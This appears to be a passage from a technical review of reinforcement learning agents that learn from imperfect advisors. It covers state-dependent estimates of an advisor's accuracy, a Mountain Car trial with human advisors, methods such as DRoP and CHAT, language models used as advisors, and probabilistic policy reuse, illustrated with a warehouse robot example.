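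The results were less clear when the agent had to ask for advice. In Tag, with an advisor who recommended at random, the agent with t = 0 soon stopped asking, averaging 0.33 questions per trial and scoring −11.3. The agent with t = 0.05 kept checking whether the advisor had improved, averaging 5.75 questions and scoring −12.6. Both did worse than the agent without advice, which scored −10.8. In RockSample with four rocks, where each question carried a 1-point penalty, neither learning agent ever asked, even when the advisor was excellent (λ = 10). An agent that starts out unsure of an advisor may therefore never gather the evidence that would change its estimate. An agent that assumed λ = 5 asked 2.65 times per trial and scored 11.8, compared with 10.2 without advice.

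A model that tracks only changes over time is easy to confuse with a state-dependent one because both let accuracy vary. It cannot distinguish a robot entering the fifth zone, where the advisor is less accurate, from an advisor who has suddenly got worse. Its estimate will catch up if the robot stays there for a week, but will always lag if the robot changes zones every few labels, and the model will have to relearn that the advisor is good in a familiar zone each time the robot returns. A state-dependent model avoids this by keeping a separate c(s) for each zone, but its estimates go out of date if the advisor studies the fifth zone and improves.

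Asmar and Kochenderfer acknowledge that reliability often changes with identifiable events, such as a new operator, and suggest tying the switches to them. Their general formula already lets the switching probability depend on the state, although the version they tested does not. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) combines state and time more directly. It models a person whose estimates of the Q-values in a state improve with the number of times he has visited that state. It requires his total error over those visits to grow more slowly than the number of visits, so his average error shrinks. A warehouse advisor like this would become reliable in the fifth zone by working there, and his experience in the other four would not help.

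### Three meanings of trust

Papers on advice use "trust" to mean the advisor's accuracy in a state, the value of following the advisor, or the probability that the agent follows the advisor. These three quantities can differ widely for the same advisor in the same state.

Suppose the robot comes to a junction and the advisor recommends going left. Going left is worth 10 points if the robot decides for itself from then on. It is worth only 2 if the robot keeps obeying, because the advisor does not know the aisles beyond the junction. Going right is worth 6.

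The advice to turn left is correct, because left has a Q-value of 10 and right has 6. These values assume that the robot acts as well as possible afterwards. If the advisor always recommends left here, c(s) = 1. But the value of following, which is the total reward the robot can expect if it obeys from here onward, is 2. A robot that used only accuracy might turn left and keep obeying, for 2 points, while comparing the value of following with the value of going right would lead it to choose right, for 6. The best plan is to take the advice once and then ignore the advisor, which earns 10. To find this plan, the robot's model must include the drop in the advisor's accuracy after the junction.

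The probability that an agent follows advice is part of its own policy. If the robot turns left and then obeys for the rest of the way with probability q, its expected score is 10(1 − q) + 2q = 10 − 8q points. Turning left is better than turning right only if q is below one half. The same correct recommendation can therefore be worth taking for one robot but not for another, depending on how likely each is to obey later.

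An advisor's accuracy can also be low in states where following the advice has high value. An advisor who always recommends an action worth 4.9 when the best is worth 5.0 has an accuracy of zero, but following the advice loses only 0.1. Some algorithms therefore learn the value of following directly from rewards and never estimate accuracy.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) distinguish the probability that a robot follows an order, which they call obedience, from the probability that the order is optimal. In their model, a person knows what she wants and the robot has to infer it from her orders. They prove that the two probabilities converge as the robot learns her preferences, so it ends up obeying only when the order is optimal. In most of their analysis, though, the robot's action doesn't affect the next state, which rules out cases like the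 junction.

Other methods set the probability of following advice by a schedule. In *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a trained teacher advises a student only in states the teacher recognises. As the student improves, it reaches such states more often, so the teacher offers more advice, but a decay factor steadily lowers the share the student accepts. That falling share does not show that the teacher is getting worse. Methods that reuse stored advice with a set probability also control how often the agent follows it, regardless of its quality.

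### Reversing bad advice

An agent that knows c(s) is below one half can reverse binary advice in state s, as Advise does in the fifth zone if it uses c(s) = 0.30. The expertise formula and the λ model with λ ≥ 0 cannot reverse advice, because they do not allow accuracy below chance.

Reversal works less well for recommendations than for binary labels. If an advisor chooses among eight actions, is right 30% of the time, and spreads his errors evenly, his choice is still the best guess, because each of the other actions has only a 10% chance of being optimal. If he is right 5% of the time, the robot mainly learns which action to avoid. Each of the other seven has about a 14% chance of being optimal, and the robot gains about 0.05 bits of information out of a possible three. A binary label with 5% accuracy would give it 0.71 bits out of a possible one.

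Even with binary labels, reversal is sound only if the low accuracy applies to the judgement being reversed. Suppose 70% of the advisor's labels in the fifth zone concern which end of an aisle to enter and are all wrong, while the other 30% concern stopping for people and are all right. His accuracy in the zone is 30%. Reversing every label would raise it to 70%, but would also teach the robot that stopping for a person is wrong. Splitting the zone's states into aisle entrances and encounters with people would solve the problem, since his accuracy would be 0 and 1 respectively. A robot that cannot make this split should set c(s) to 0.5 so that it ignores the labels. It will learn more slowly but will not pick up a dangerous habit from them.

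The robot also needs good evidence that accuracy is below one half. An advisor who was guessing would get three or fewer labels right out of ten about 17% of the time, so a score of three out of ten is weak grounds for reversing the labels. Thirty out of a hundred would be strong grounds, if the labels are independent and the advisor has not since learned the zone.

The robot may also mistake correct advice for errors, because it judges the advisor's labels against its own estimates, which are poor early in training, or against a reward function that may leave something out. For example, if the advisor objects to a route because the floor is slippery and the rewards don't account for slipping, his correct labels will look like errors. Milli and colleagues found a similar effect with orders. A robot whose model omitted features that the person cared about obeyed her less than it should have,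 whereas one with irrelevant extra features obeyed her more. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should make them err towards obedience while their models of people remain unreliable. The warehouse robot should therefore test a reversal where a mistake would do little harm, such as at an empty aisle, before relying on it in traffic.

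## Whether real advisors' errors cluster in particular states

Estimating c(s) is worthwhile only if real advisors are much better in some states than in others. Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, argue that someone who misunderstands part of a task will give wrong advice there and useful advice elsewhere. This is plausible, but they programmed the simulated advisor in their 4 × 5 grid to err in one particular square. They also studied 28 people sorting objects with a robot, looking for signs of uncertainty in slow answers and facial movements. The uneven errors in Kessler Faulkner and colleagues' robot experiment came from a camera. The most direct evidence about people comes from the human trial that Bignold and colleagues published in 2022, which recorded accuracy state by state.

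### The Mountain Car trial

Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning each watched one agent learn Mountain Car. Ten gave evaluative advice by pressing a key for yes or no after an action. A yes added 1 to the agent's reward and a no subtracted 1. The other ten gave informative advice by pressing a key for left or right, which the agent always obeyed. Both groups could also do nothing. They had 500 milliseconds to respond at each step but could adjust this limit during the session.

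All twenty participants first had a five-minute introduction that included the solution, which is to drive as high as possible on one side, then turn round and accelerate the other way. Bignold and colleagues state the optimal policy as accelerating in whichever direction the car is already moving. To map accuracy, they divided position and velocity into 20 bands each, giving 400 states, some of which the car can never reach.

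The paper plots each group's accuracy and availability without printing the averages, but it reports that the informative group was almost twice as accurate as the evaluative group and gave advice on almost twice as large a share of steps. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the evaluative group's accuracy cannot have been much above 50%, which is about what guessing would achieve. The difference in accuracy is far too large to be chance (t = 14.6). The difference in availability is less certain (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues count it as significant only because they set their threshold at 0.1146 instead of the usual 0.05, and 0.1146 is also the p-value of one of their questionnaire results.

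In the state-by-state maps, informative advice was accurate in most states, and its errors were concentrated in the middle of the environment, where the best action changes. The accuracy of evaluative advice varied widely from state to state, and Bignold and colleagues saw no obvious pattern. Both groups of advisors gave advice most often in states at the edges of the map, which the car reached only after the agent had learned to drive well.

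### Few labels and late key presses

The participants gave advice on an average of 9.15 steps each, or about 183 steps in total. The informative group advised on more than twice as many steps as the evaluative group, so the evaluative map has at most about 61 labels for 400 states. A state with one label can only have an accuracy of 0% or 100%, so an advisor who was right half the time in every state would also produce a map that varied widely without a pattern. The evaluative map therefore cannot show whether competence was even or uneven. The informative map is better evidence because it has more labels and its errors form a pattern with a likely cause.

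Bignold and colleagues think participants' errors come from delay rather than poor knowledge. If a participant presses "right" too late, the recommendation applies to the next state. The best action is usually the same in that state, so the advice still counts as correct unless the car has just changed direction. Late recommendations should therefore produce errors mainly where the best action changes, which is where the errors occurred.

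Delay does more harm to evaluative advice because a late yes or no applies to a later action. Suppose a participant judges every action correctly, but each verdict arrives one step late. By then the agent has chosen again at random from its three actions (left, right or no acceleration), so a late yes is right one time in three and a late no two times in three. About 66% of the verdicts in the trial were positive, so this participant's accuracy would be about 45%. If only half the verdicts were late, it would be about 72%.

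*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that human feedback typically comes 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event it refers to. With a window of half a second, many verdicts would be late. But about nine in ten would have to be late to bring a perfect judge down to 50%, so delay probably explains only part of the evaluative group's poor result.

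Errors caused by delay also have a simpler remedy than a state-dependent model. COACH, a learning algorithm introduced by MacGlashan and colleagues, credits feedback to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. They used it to train a robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds covered roughly 6 to 24 decisions. Shifting the feedback back corrects the timing in every state without estimating accuracy separately for each one.

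### Feedback that depends on the learner

Evaluative accuracy can also vary because people judge a learner against its past behaviour. Advise and several similar algorithms assume that feedback on an action does not depend on what the learner usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption by asking online workers to train a virtual dog, which actually followed a script, to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones.

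The experimenters told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a safe detour, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. The dog behaved this way for two episodes, then took the detour in the third regardless of its history. Participants rated every step on a scale from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward). These are their ratings for the first step of the third episode, which was the same action in the same state for all of them.

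| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the detour if the dog had been bad and criticise it otherwise. The praise counts as wrong advice because the detour is not the shortest route, even though the people who gave it had the same instructions as those who criticised it.

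MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than the learner's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the total reward the learner can expect from state s if it behaves as usual, and Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it first takes action a. Suppose the shortest route is worth 10, the detour 6 and the path through the green squares 0. The detour then has an advantage of 6 for a bad dog and −4 for a good one, which matches the praise and the criticism. For an alright dog the advantage is 0, so people should have been indifferent. Instead they gave it the lowest average rating, although the difference from the good dog's rating was not statistically significant. Perhaps they were punishing it for failing to improve.

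This makes it hard to tell whether a state is new to the advisor or only to the agent. Suppose the warehouse advisor knows all five zones perfectly, but the robot has just started work in the fifth. He might praise a mediocre route there because it is better than the robot's last attempt, and criticise an equally mediocre route in a zone where the robot usually does well. His labels would be less accurate in the fifth zone, and a state-dependent model would attribute this to ignorance of the zone. Its estimate of his accuracy there would be out of date once the robot improved.

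An advisor who praises everything is an extreme case, since his accuracy in a state equals the share of the agent's actions there that are correct. At least one participant in the Mountain Car trial gave only positive feedback. Informative advice should have less of this problem because the advisor recommends an action instead of judging the one the agent just took.

### Silence and tiredness

An advisor who stays silent whenever he is unsure can be accurate in every state even if his knowledge is patchy. In the Mountain Car trial, participants gave less advice in the centre of the map, and the informative group also made most of its errors there. They may have found those decisions harder or run out of time.

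Tiredness can make accuracy look state-dependent because learners reach different states at different times. Bignold and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who had to answer a learner's constant questions said they would "turn their brain off". In their own trial, though, people advised most often in the edge states, which were usually the last they saw before stopping. They gave only about nine pieces of advice each, so they probably had little time to tire.

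The participants may also have improved during the session, since both groups said they understood the task better afterwards. An untrained agent starts at low speed near the bottom of the valley, so advice on those states came disproportionately from people who were still getting used to the task. With only one episode per person, the trial cannot separate the effect of the state from the effect of practice.

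### Language models as advisors

None of the 2025 and 2026 studies found for this report compares how often a language model gives a reinforcement learner wrong advice in different types of situations. Language models should be easier to study than people, because an experimenter can query a model about thousands of states without fatigue affecting the answers.

Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, come closest to testing whether errors cluster in particular states. Their language model read a text map of a room in BabyAI, a set of simulated tasks with written instructions, and suggested the next action. They checked 30 randomly chosen suggestions by hand and found that 73% were optimal. The model read the map correctly 76% of the time, and when it did, its reasoning was sound 84% of the time. Both the reading and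 the reasoning were therefore correct in only about 64% of suggestions, so about three of the 30 must have been optimal despite a mistake. With so few suggestions, the true share that were optimal could be anywhere from about 56% to 86%. The sample covered three tasks but was too small to compare them.

Their training results give an indirect comparison. The table shows how often agents succeeded after training without hints, with the language model's hints every five steps, and with equally frequent hints from a program that plans optimally.

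| Task | No hints | Language model | Optimal hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a particular door | 74.2% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| Pick up an object at a described location | 17.2% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

The language model's hints produced about half the improvement that optimal hints did in the pick-up task, but only about 4% of it in the door task. The model may have given worse advice about doors, but the agents may also have differed in how well they learned to use imperfect hints. Even if the advice was worse, comparing whole tasks would reveal little about whether errors cluster in particular states within a task.

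In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) tested two small Qwen2.5 models as advisors. Requesting advice at every step lowered the average return from 0.093 to about 0.057 in one BabyAI task and from 0.124 to about 0.06 in another. They also tested a controller that requested advice only when the predicted value of the advice exceeded its cost. It made about 80 requests instead of 3,400 and raised the return in the first task to about 0.12, but it did not help in the second.

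However, asking the same number of questions as early as possible worked about as well as letting the controller choose when to ask. If the language models had been much more reliable in certain recognisable states, choosing when to ask should have helped more. This is only weak evidence against clustering, because the controller asked where the expected gain from advice was largest, and advice can be accurate without being useful. Shihab and colleagues varied an advisor's reliability by state, but only in a simulated task.

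In Kadkol and Wong (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, a language model writes a program that recommends actions. When the program had only the agent's limited view, it sometimes sent the agent in circles or made it alternate between two actions. Kadkol and Wong found these faults hard to quantify because they could not trace them to a single part of the program. For their controlled tests, they started with a program that had access to the full state and solved the task optimally. They then made its advice uneven by replacing one or two of its skills, such as finding the key or opening the door, with random actions.

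Even when accuracy varies greatly between states, the variation may not affect the outcome. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) tested policies that language models wrote to control a system directly rather than to advise a learner. Two of them chose an optimal action in only 39% of states but did as well as an optimal policy, because all their mistakes were in states that did not affect the goal.

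### Unevenness and unfamiliarity

The human evidence supports only the claim that recommendations were less accurate in some states than in others, probably because of delay. It does not show that errors cluster in unfamiliar states. In the Mountain Car trial, the whole task was new to all twenty participants and the rule they learned beforehand covered every state, so the trial could not compare familiar states with unfamiliar ones.

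A better test would vary only what advisors know. Experimenters could train each person in four of the five zones of a simulated warehouse, leaving out a randomly chosen one, and then ask everyone to judge the same recorded robot moves from all five zones. Showing the moves in random order would spread any tiredness across the zones, and setting no time limit would remove time pressure. If people did worse in the zone they had missed, unfamiliarity would be the likely cause. The test would also show whether their accuracy there fell below 50%, the point at which trusting their labels becomes harmful.

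## Learning from reward where to follow one advisor

An agent that receives rewards can judge advice by its results, so nobody needs to map the advisor's accuracy in advance. Dynamic Reuse of Prior (DRoP), an algorithm from 2018, keeps two running scores in every state, one for the advisor and one for the agent's own policy, and usually follows whichever scores higher. It developed from a method that judged an advisor only by how predictable the advisor was.

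### Predicting the advisor

*Improving Reinforcement Learning with Confidence-Based Demonstrations* (Wang and Taylor, 2017) introduced the method Confidence Human Agent Transfer (CHAT). The advisor first performs the task for a few recorded episodes. A classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into categories, then uses the recording to predict which action the advisor would take in a given state. During training, the agent consults the classifier with a probability that shrinks over time. If the classifier's confidence in its prediction reaches a threshold, the agent takes the predicted action. Otherwise it takes a default action, such as doing nothing. An older method, Human Agent Transfer (HAT), works similarly but has no threshold.

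CHAT's confidence varies from state to state, but it measures how predictable the advisor is, not whether he is right. Wang and Taylor tested this measure in a version of the video game Mario by training CHAT's classifier on recordings of a program with a fixed policy. The classifier's predictions matched the program's choices more often at higher confidence thresholds. They did not check in this test whether those choices were good.

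The warehouse advisor is most predictable where he is wrong. He enters every aisle from the north, even in the fifth zone, where doing so is a mistake, so a classifier would predict that choice with near certainty. In a familiar zone with two equally good routes, he might take each half the time, so the classifier's confidence would be about 50% even though both choices are right.

Wang and Taylor's results in Keepaway, a simulated football game in which three players keep the ball from two opponents, include an example of this. A person demonstrated both a varied strategy, which kept the ball for 10.1 seconds on average, and a novice's strategy, which kept it for 7.45 seconds. HAT's decision tree correctly classified 86% of the actions in the novice's strategy but only 67% of those in the varied one.

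CHAT nevertheless learned well from the novice demonstrations, which raised the agent's starting score by 3.49, compared with 3.37 for the varied strategy. Wang and Taylor credit the threshold, which filters out uncertain predictions. The default action may also have helped. The classifiers covered only the two kinds of pass, so the agent presumably held the ball when neither prediction was confident enough, and holding is often the right choice in this game.

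### Two scores for every state

DRoP keeps the classifier but tests its advice against reward. Wang and Taylor (2018), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reuse of Prior Knowledge*, give each state a score CP(s) for the advisor's recorded knowledge and a score CQ(s) for the agent's own Q-values. After each step, the agent updates the score of whichever source chose the action:

C(s) ← (1 − F) × C(s) + F × [G + γ C(s′)]

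This is the same kind of correction that Q-learning makes, but applied to a source of actions instead of a single action. F is the learning rate and G is the reward, which for CQ are α and r. For CP, the classifier's confidence P can enter in one of two places.

The dynamic rate update sets F = α × P and does not change the reward. When the classifier has low confidence in its prediction of the advisor's action, CP changes more slowly but still moves towards the same value. The dynamic confidence update keeps F = α and sets G = P × r / r_max, where r_max is the largest reward or penalty in the task, which changes the value that CP approaches. Low confidence reduces the reward for a success, but it also reduces the penalty for a failure, which seems undesirable.

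The dynamic confidence update also puts CP and CQ on different scales. In Cartpole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the agent earns 1 point per step and loses 500 if the pole falls. CP therefore receives at most 1/500 of a point for a good step, while CQ receives a whole point. If the method is applied as written, comparing the two favours the agent's own policy in almost every state where the pole is safe. Yet the two updates gave nearly the same final scores in Cartpole, 2,383 and 2,411, so either the program rescaled the confidence scores or the exact value of CP matters less than the method implies.

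Suppose the warehouse robot is in a state where CP = 6 and CQ = 3, with α = 0.25, γ = 0.9 and P = 0.8. It follows the advisor, loses 8 points in a traffic jam and arrives in a state where CP = 10. Under the dynamic rate update, F = 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and the new score is

CP(s) = 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−8 + 0.9 × 10) = 5

CQ stays at 3 because the robot's own policy did not choose the action.

Wang and Taylor propose three rules for choosing between the sources. The hard rule takes the source with the higher score, so on its next visit the robot would follow the advisor again. The soft rule makes a random choice, following the advisor with probability

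(tanh(CP/R) + 1) / (tanh(CP/R) + tanh(CQ/R) + 2)

where R is the larger of the two scores, ignoring minus signs, and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With scores of 5 and 3, the robot follows the advisor 53% of the time. The mixed rule uses the soft rule with probability ε and the hard rule otherwise. With ε = 0.1, the robot would follow him in 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.53 ≈ 95% of its choices between the two sources.

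Under the soft rule, each of the two sources always has at least about a 12% chance of selection, because R rescales the confidence scores. The rule is therefore more cautious than Wang and Taylor suggest when they write that a source with very low confidence has almost no chance of selection.

### Results in Cartpole and Mario

Wang and Taylor published a revised version under a longer title, *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reuse of Prior Knowledge from Human and Agent Demonstrations* (2019). For the main comparison, a trained program supplied 20 episodes of demonstrations in each game, averaging 821 steps in Cartpole and 1,512 points in Mario. They also tested DAgger, an imitation method that learns to predict the advisor's actions and does not use rewards. The early gain in the table is the improvement over an unaided learner at the start of training. Each figure is an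 average over ten runs.

| Method | Cartpole, early gain | Cartpole, final score | Mario, early gain | Mario, final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without advice | – | 951 | – | 1,569 |
| HAT | 201 | 1,444 | 651 | 1,577 |
| CHAT | 258 | 1,766 | 1,046 | 1,574 |
| DAgger | 144 | 1,651 | 437 | 1,526 |
| DRoP (neural network, dynamic rate update) | 303 | 2,411 | 915 | 1,779 |

CHAT started better than DRoP in Mario but finished no better than an unaided learner. Its performance dipped as the probability of consulting the advisor fell, which Wang and Taylor attribute to the agent having to explore again without the advisor's guidance. DRoP has no schedule for lowering this probability, because the agent uses the scores to decide when to stop following the advisor.

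They then varied the quality of the demonstrations, from random actions to those of the trained program used above. Each cell lists the Cartpole figure first, then the Mario figure.

| Demonstrations | Demonstrator's score | Early gain | Final score | Share of actions from advice at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15 / −245 | −5 / −52 | 942 / 1,552 | 2% / 1% |
| Poor | 217 / 315 | 153 / 336 | 1,453 / 1,582 | 12% / 8% |
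| Fair | 435 / 761 | 211 / 512 | 1,765 / 1,601 | 17% / 15% |
| Good | 613 / 1,102 | 278 / 784 | 2,080 / 1,695 | 21% / 19% |
| Best | 821 / 1,512 | 303 / 906 | 2,411 / 1,779 | 32% / 28% |

Random demonstrations hurt performance at first, but the agent learned to ignore them and ended close to the unaided scores of 951 and 1,569. In Cartpole, the standard deviation of final scores across runs was about 140, so a lasting loss of several dozen points could easily have gone undetected in ten runs.

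More surprisingly, the poor demonstrations in Cartpole, which averaged only 217 steps, helped the agent reach 1,453, far above the 951 it reached unaided. The demonstrator may have been useful in some states despite performing badly overall, which a state-dependent method should be able to exploit. But the demonstrations may also have just helped the agent reach better states early on. Wang and Taylor do not report where in the task the agent followed the advice.

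The experiments also don't measure how much state-dependence helps. No demonstrator was deliberately made expert in one part of the task and incompetent in another, and no agent used a single score for the advisor across all states. A single score would probably have been enough to reject random demonstrations, since they are bad everywhere.

The pseudocode for the mixed rule contradicts the formula for the soft rule. It swaps the two outcomes, so that the source with the lower score gets the higher probability, and the 2019 version repeats the swap. The results suggest that this is only a printing error. Wang and Taylor set ε to 0.1 and also use it as the probability that the agent acts randomly instead of consulting either source. Under the pseudocode, the advisor would receive more than half of the soft choices wherever his score was lower, so the agent would follow the advice in at least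 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 4.5% of steps. With random demonstrations, it did so in only 2% and 1%. The formula allows shares as low as 1.1%. Banerjee, Vittanala and Taylor (2019), in *Team learning from human demonstration with coordination confidence*, also use the formula's version.

### Can bad advice do lasting harm?

In the 2018 preprint, Wang and Taylor argue that DRoP cannot harm the final result, however bad the advice is. They reason that Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-values. If the advisor's score in a state is at least as high as the agent's after convergence, following the advisor there earns at least as much. If the advisor's score is lower, the mixed rule follows the advisor with a probability below ε, which is no worse than ordinary exploration. The published version omits this proof, though its introduction still mentions guaranteeing convergence.

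The conclusion is plausible for a table of Q-values, but most of the protection comes from Q-learning, which can learn the value of an action no matter who chose it. DRoP's advice doesn't directly change the rewards or the Q-values. As long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, it will eventually learn the right values whatever the advisor recommends. If the robot loses points each time it enters a fifth-zone aisle from the north, it will learn to enter from the south, and CP will fall in that zone while staying high in the four old ones.

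The same argument limits what good advice can achieve. No advisor can beat the optimal policy, so advice can improve the agent's performance only until the agent has learned that policy. At the end of the Cartpole experiment, DRoP scored 2,411 and the unaided learner scored 951. This gap is consistent with the limit, because the unaided learner had either not finished learning or could not represent a better policy with the continuous states divided into coarse groups.

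The hard rule can also keep the agent from using what it has learned. Suppose CP = 4 and CQ = 0 in some state. The hard rule always chooses the advisor, so CQ never changes. The agent may learn an action worth 10 through random exploration. But in the preprint's pseudocode random actions update neither CP nor CQ, so the agent keeps following the advisor and getting 4. The mixed rule fixes this by giving the agent's own policy about 3.6% of the choices. In the preprint's Cartpole results with the dynamic rate update, the final score was 1,989 with the hard rule, 2,111 with the soft rule and 2,411 with the mixed one.

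The soft rule has the opposite problem, because it never stops following bad advice. Banerjee and colleagues used it in three tasks for pairs of cooperating agents. In Block Dudes, where two agents stack blocks to climb to their goals, DRoP agents needed 48.2 steps by the end of training, compared with 39.9 for CHAT agents. DRoP did slightly better than CHAT in a navigation task, and they were almost equal in a furniture-moving task. The DRoP agents had two sources of advice and would always follow one or the other for at least 21% of their choices. This may explain the result in Block Dudes, since CHAT's reliance on advice fades over time. Wang and Taylor's proof would not cover these agents, because it requires an agent to follow inferior advice with a probability below ε.

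Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, used a different learning algorithm to train agents that asked a vision-language model for an action whenever they were uncertain. The agent took the suggested action and also trained its policy to copy it. In LavaGap, a small navigation task, an unaided agent scored 0.945 after 100,000 steps, while one with a random teacher scored 0. Bonetta and colleagues caution that their method is not designed to withstand such teachers.

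Agents also had trouble without copying, scoring 0 in LavaGap even with a rule-based teacher that gave perfect advice. They learned with PPO, which improves a policy using actions the policy itself chose, so the policy updates excluded advised actions. An untrained agent is uncertain almost everywhere, so it probably asked for advice at nearly every step and had almost no actions of its own to learn from. Q-learning avoids this problem because it can also learn from the advisor's actions.

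The benefit of good advice can also last throughout a long experiment. Bonetta and colleagues trained agents for 5 million steps on tasks with rare rewards. The table compares the best scores.

| Task | Without advice | With a rule-based teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole | 0.003 | 0.997 |
| Build a sum equal to 12 from two cards | 0 | 10 |
| Match the suit of a card five times in a row | 0.007 | 1 |
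| LavaGap | 0.945 | 0.945 |

In LavaGap, the unaided agent could find the reward, so advice made no difference in the end. In the other three environments, the unaided agent hardly ever succeeded. It did not catch up with the advised agent in 5 million steps, though it might eventually have done so with unlimited exploration. The gain from advice is therefore temporary only when the agent can find enough reward on its own.

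### When control changes hands

DRoP never estimates the advisor's accuracy. CP(s) is closer to the value of following the advisor, because the update adds the reward for following for one step to CP(s′), the score for continuing to follow. During an episode, however, the agent may follow the advisor in one state and its own policy in the next.

In the earlier junction example, going left was worth 10 points if the robot then decided for itself, but only 2 if it kept obeying the advisor. Going right was worth 6. Ignoring discounting, CP at the junction is 2. If the robot's own policy currently goes right, CQ is 6, so the robot rejects the advice to go left under the hard rule, even though the advice is correct. The robot can still discover the better plan if it happens to go left while exploring and then follows its own policy. Q-learning then gradually raises the value of going left to 10.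 CQ can then rise to 10, but CP stays at 2 even though the advisor was right.

Switching can also leave scores out of date. If the robot always takes over in the next state, it never updates CP there. In Banerjee and colleagues' implementation, CP starts as the classifier's confidence and CQ starts at zero. The score at the junction could then depend partly on how predictable the advisor is in a state where the robot has never tested his advice.

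*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011) had already compared values of this kind. Its agent estimates a mentor's value and its own in each state, and imitates the mentor where the mentor's value is higher. The agent can see the results of the mentor's actions but not the actions themselves, so it chooses whichever of its own actions seems most likely to have the same effect.

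A single set of Q-values for both sources handles switching better. Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy to imitate demonstrations and another from rewards. In each state, both propose an action, and the agent takes the one with the higher Q-value. The updates assume that it will make the same kind of choice at every later step:

target = r + γ × the higher of Q(s′, a_advisor) and Q(s′, a_agent)

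In the junction example, going left is worth 10 under this rule once the values of the later states are accurate, because the target is calculated as if the robot will stop obeying when its own policy is better. On a real robot that had to hang up a cloth, the method did 2.4 times as well as the second-best reinforcement learning method. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the method to teams and notes the further benefit that value can spread from states the imitation policy reaches before the agent's own policy can.

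Hu and colleagues warn that always choosing the action with the higher Q-value can leave the agent stuck, as DRoP's hard rule can. If the optimal action starts with too low an estimate, the agent may never try it. Their softer version chooses at random but favours the higher value, and it worked better in experiments where the agent received a list of measurements instead of camera images. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) applies a similar comparison when training the policy. The robot learns to copy a stored action, which may be a human correction, only if that action has a higher Q-value than the policy's current choice.

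*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that the teacher will control every step after the current one. The teacher estimates the value of actions under this assumption, and takes over if the student's proposed action is worse than its own by more than a threshold. It may therefore block an action that would pay off only if the student stayed in control.

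Xue and colleagues prove that the teacher and student together earn at least the teacher's expected return minus (1 − β) × threshold / (1 − γ), where β measures how often the teacher intervenes, giving more weight to states where the two policies differ. With β = 0.2, a threshold of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, their expected return is at most 4 points below the teacher's. This guarantees little if the teacher is very poor, but in a driving simulator the students learned to drive well within 200,000 steps with a strong, medium or weak teacher. In a rival method, the teacher intervened whenever the student's action differed too much from its own, and students did much worse with the weaker teachers. Like DRoP, the value-based method needs rewards to distinguish a useful difference from a mistake.

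### Asking for more demonstrations

Wang and Taylor also used CP to decide where the agent should ask for help. A human expert first recorded 20 episodes of Mario. After a short training period, the agent compared the average CP around its current position with the average over the episode. If the local average was lower, it asked the same expert to demonstrate the next 20 actions.

| Demonstrations | Recording time | Early gain | Final score |
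|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 623 seconds | 862 | 1,684 |
| Requested by the agent | 348 seconds | 1,214 | 1,736 |

The requested demonstrations took 44% less time to record and gave the agent a much better start, though the final scores differed by only about 3%. Wang and Taylor conclude that the agent asked for what it needed. A comparison with the same number of requests in randomly chosen states would have tested this better, since short demonstrations from states the agent visits might help even if it requests them at random.

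CP measures future reward, so a low CP can mean that the advice is bad, that few points are left to earn, or that danger is unavoidable. Comparing CP with the best value the agent has found in that state would help distinguish bad advice from the other two causes. Even when the advice is bad, asking the same person again helps only if the classifier misread him or had too few examples. If the warehouse robot asked its advisor for more demonstrations in the fifth zone, he would enter the aisles from the north again.

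## Reusing stored advice with a set probability

DRoP learns from reward how far to follow the advisor in each state. A simpler agent can reuse advice with a probability that its designer sets in advance and that falls during training. Researchers first used this method to let agents reuse their own old policies and later applied it to stored advice.

### Reusing an old policy

In *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2006), Fernández and Veloso have an agent reuse a policy from one task while it learns another. At every step, the agent takes the old policy's action with probability ψ and otherwise makes an ε-greedy choice from its new policy.

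The reuse probability ψ is the same for all states. In the experiments, it starts each episode at 1, and the agent multiplies it by 0.95 after every step. The probability of following the old policy is therefore 1 on the first step, about 0.5 on the 14th and about 0.1 on the 46th.

The agent's chance of reusing the old policy in a given state therefore depends only on how early in the episode it gets there. If every episode began at the same loading dock, the agent would reuse the old policy often near the dock and rarely in distant aisles, however good the policy was in either place. Fernández and Veloso started each episode at a random position, which removes most of the link between location and reuse.

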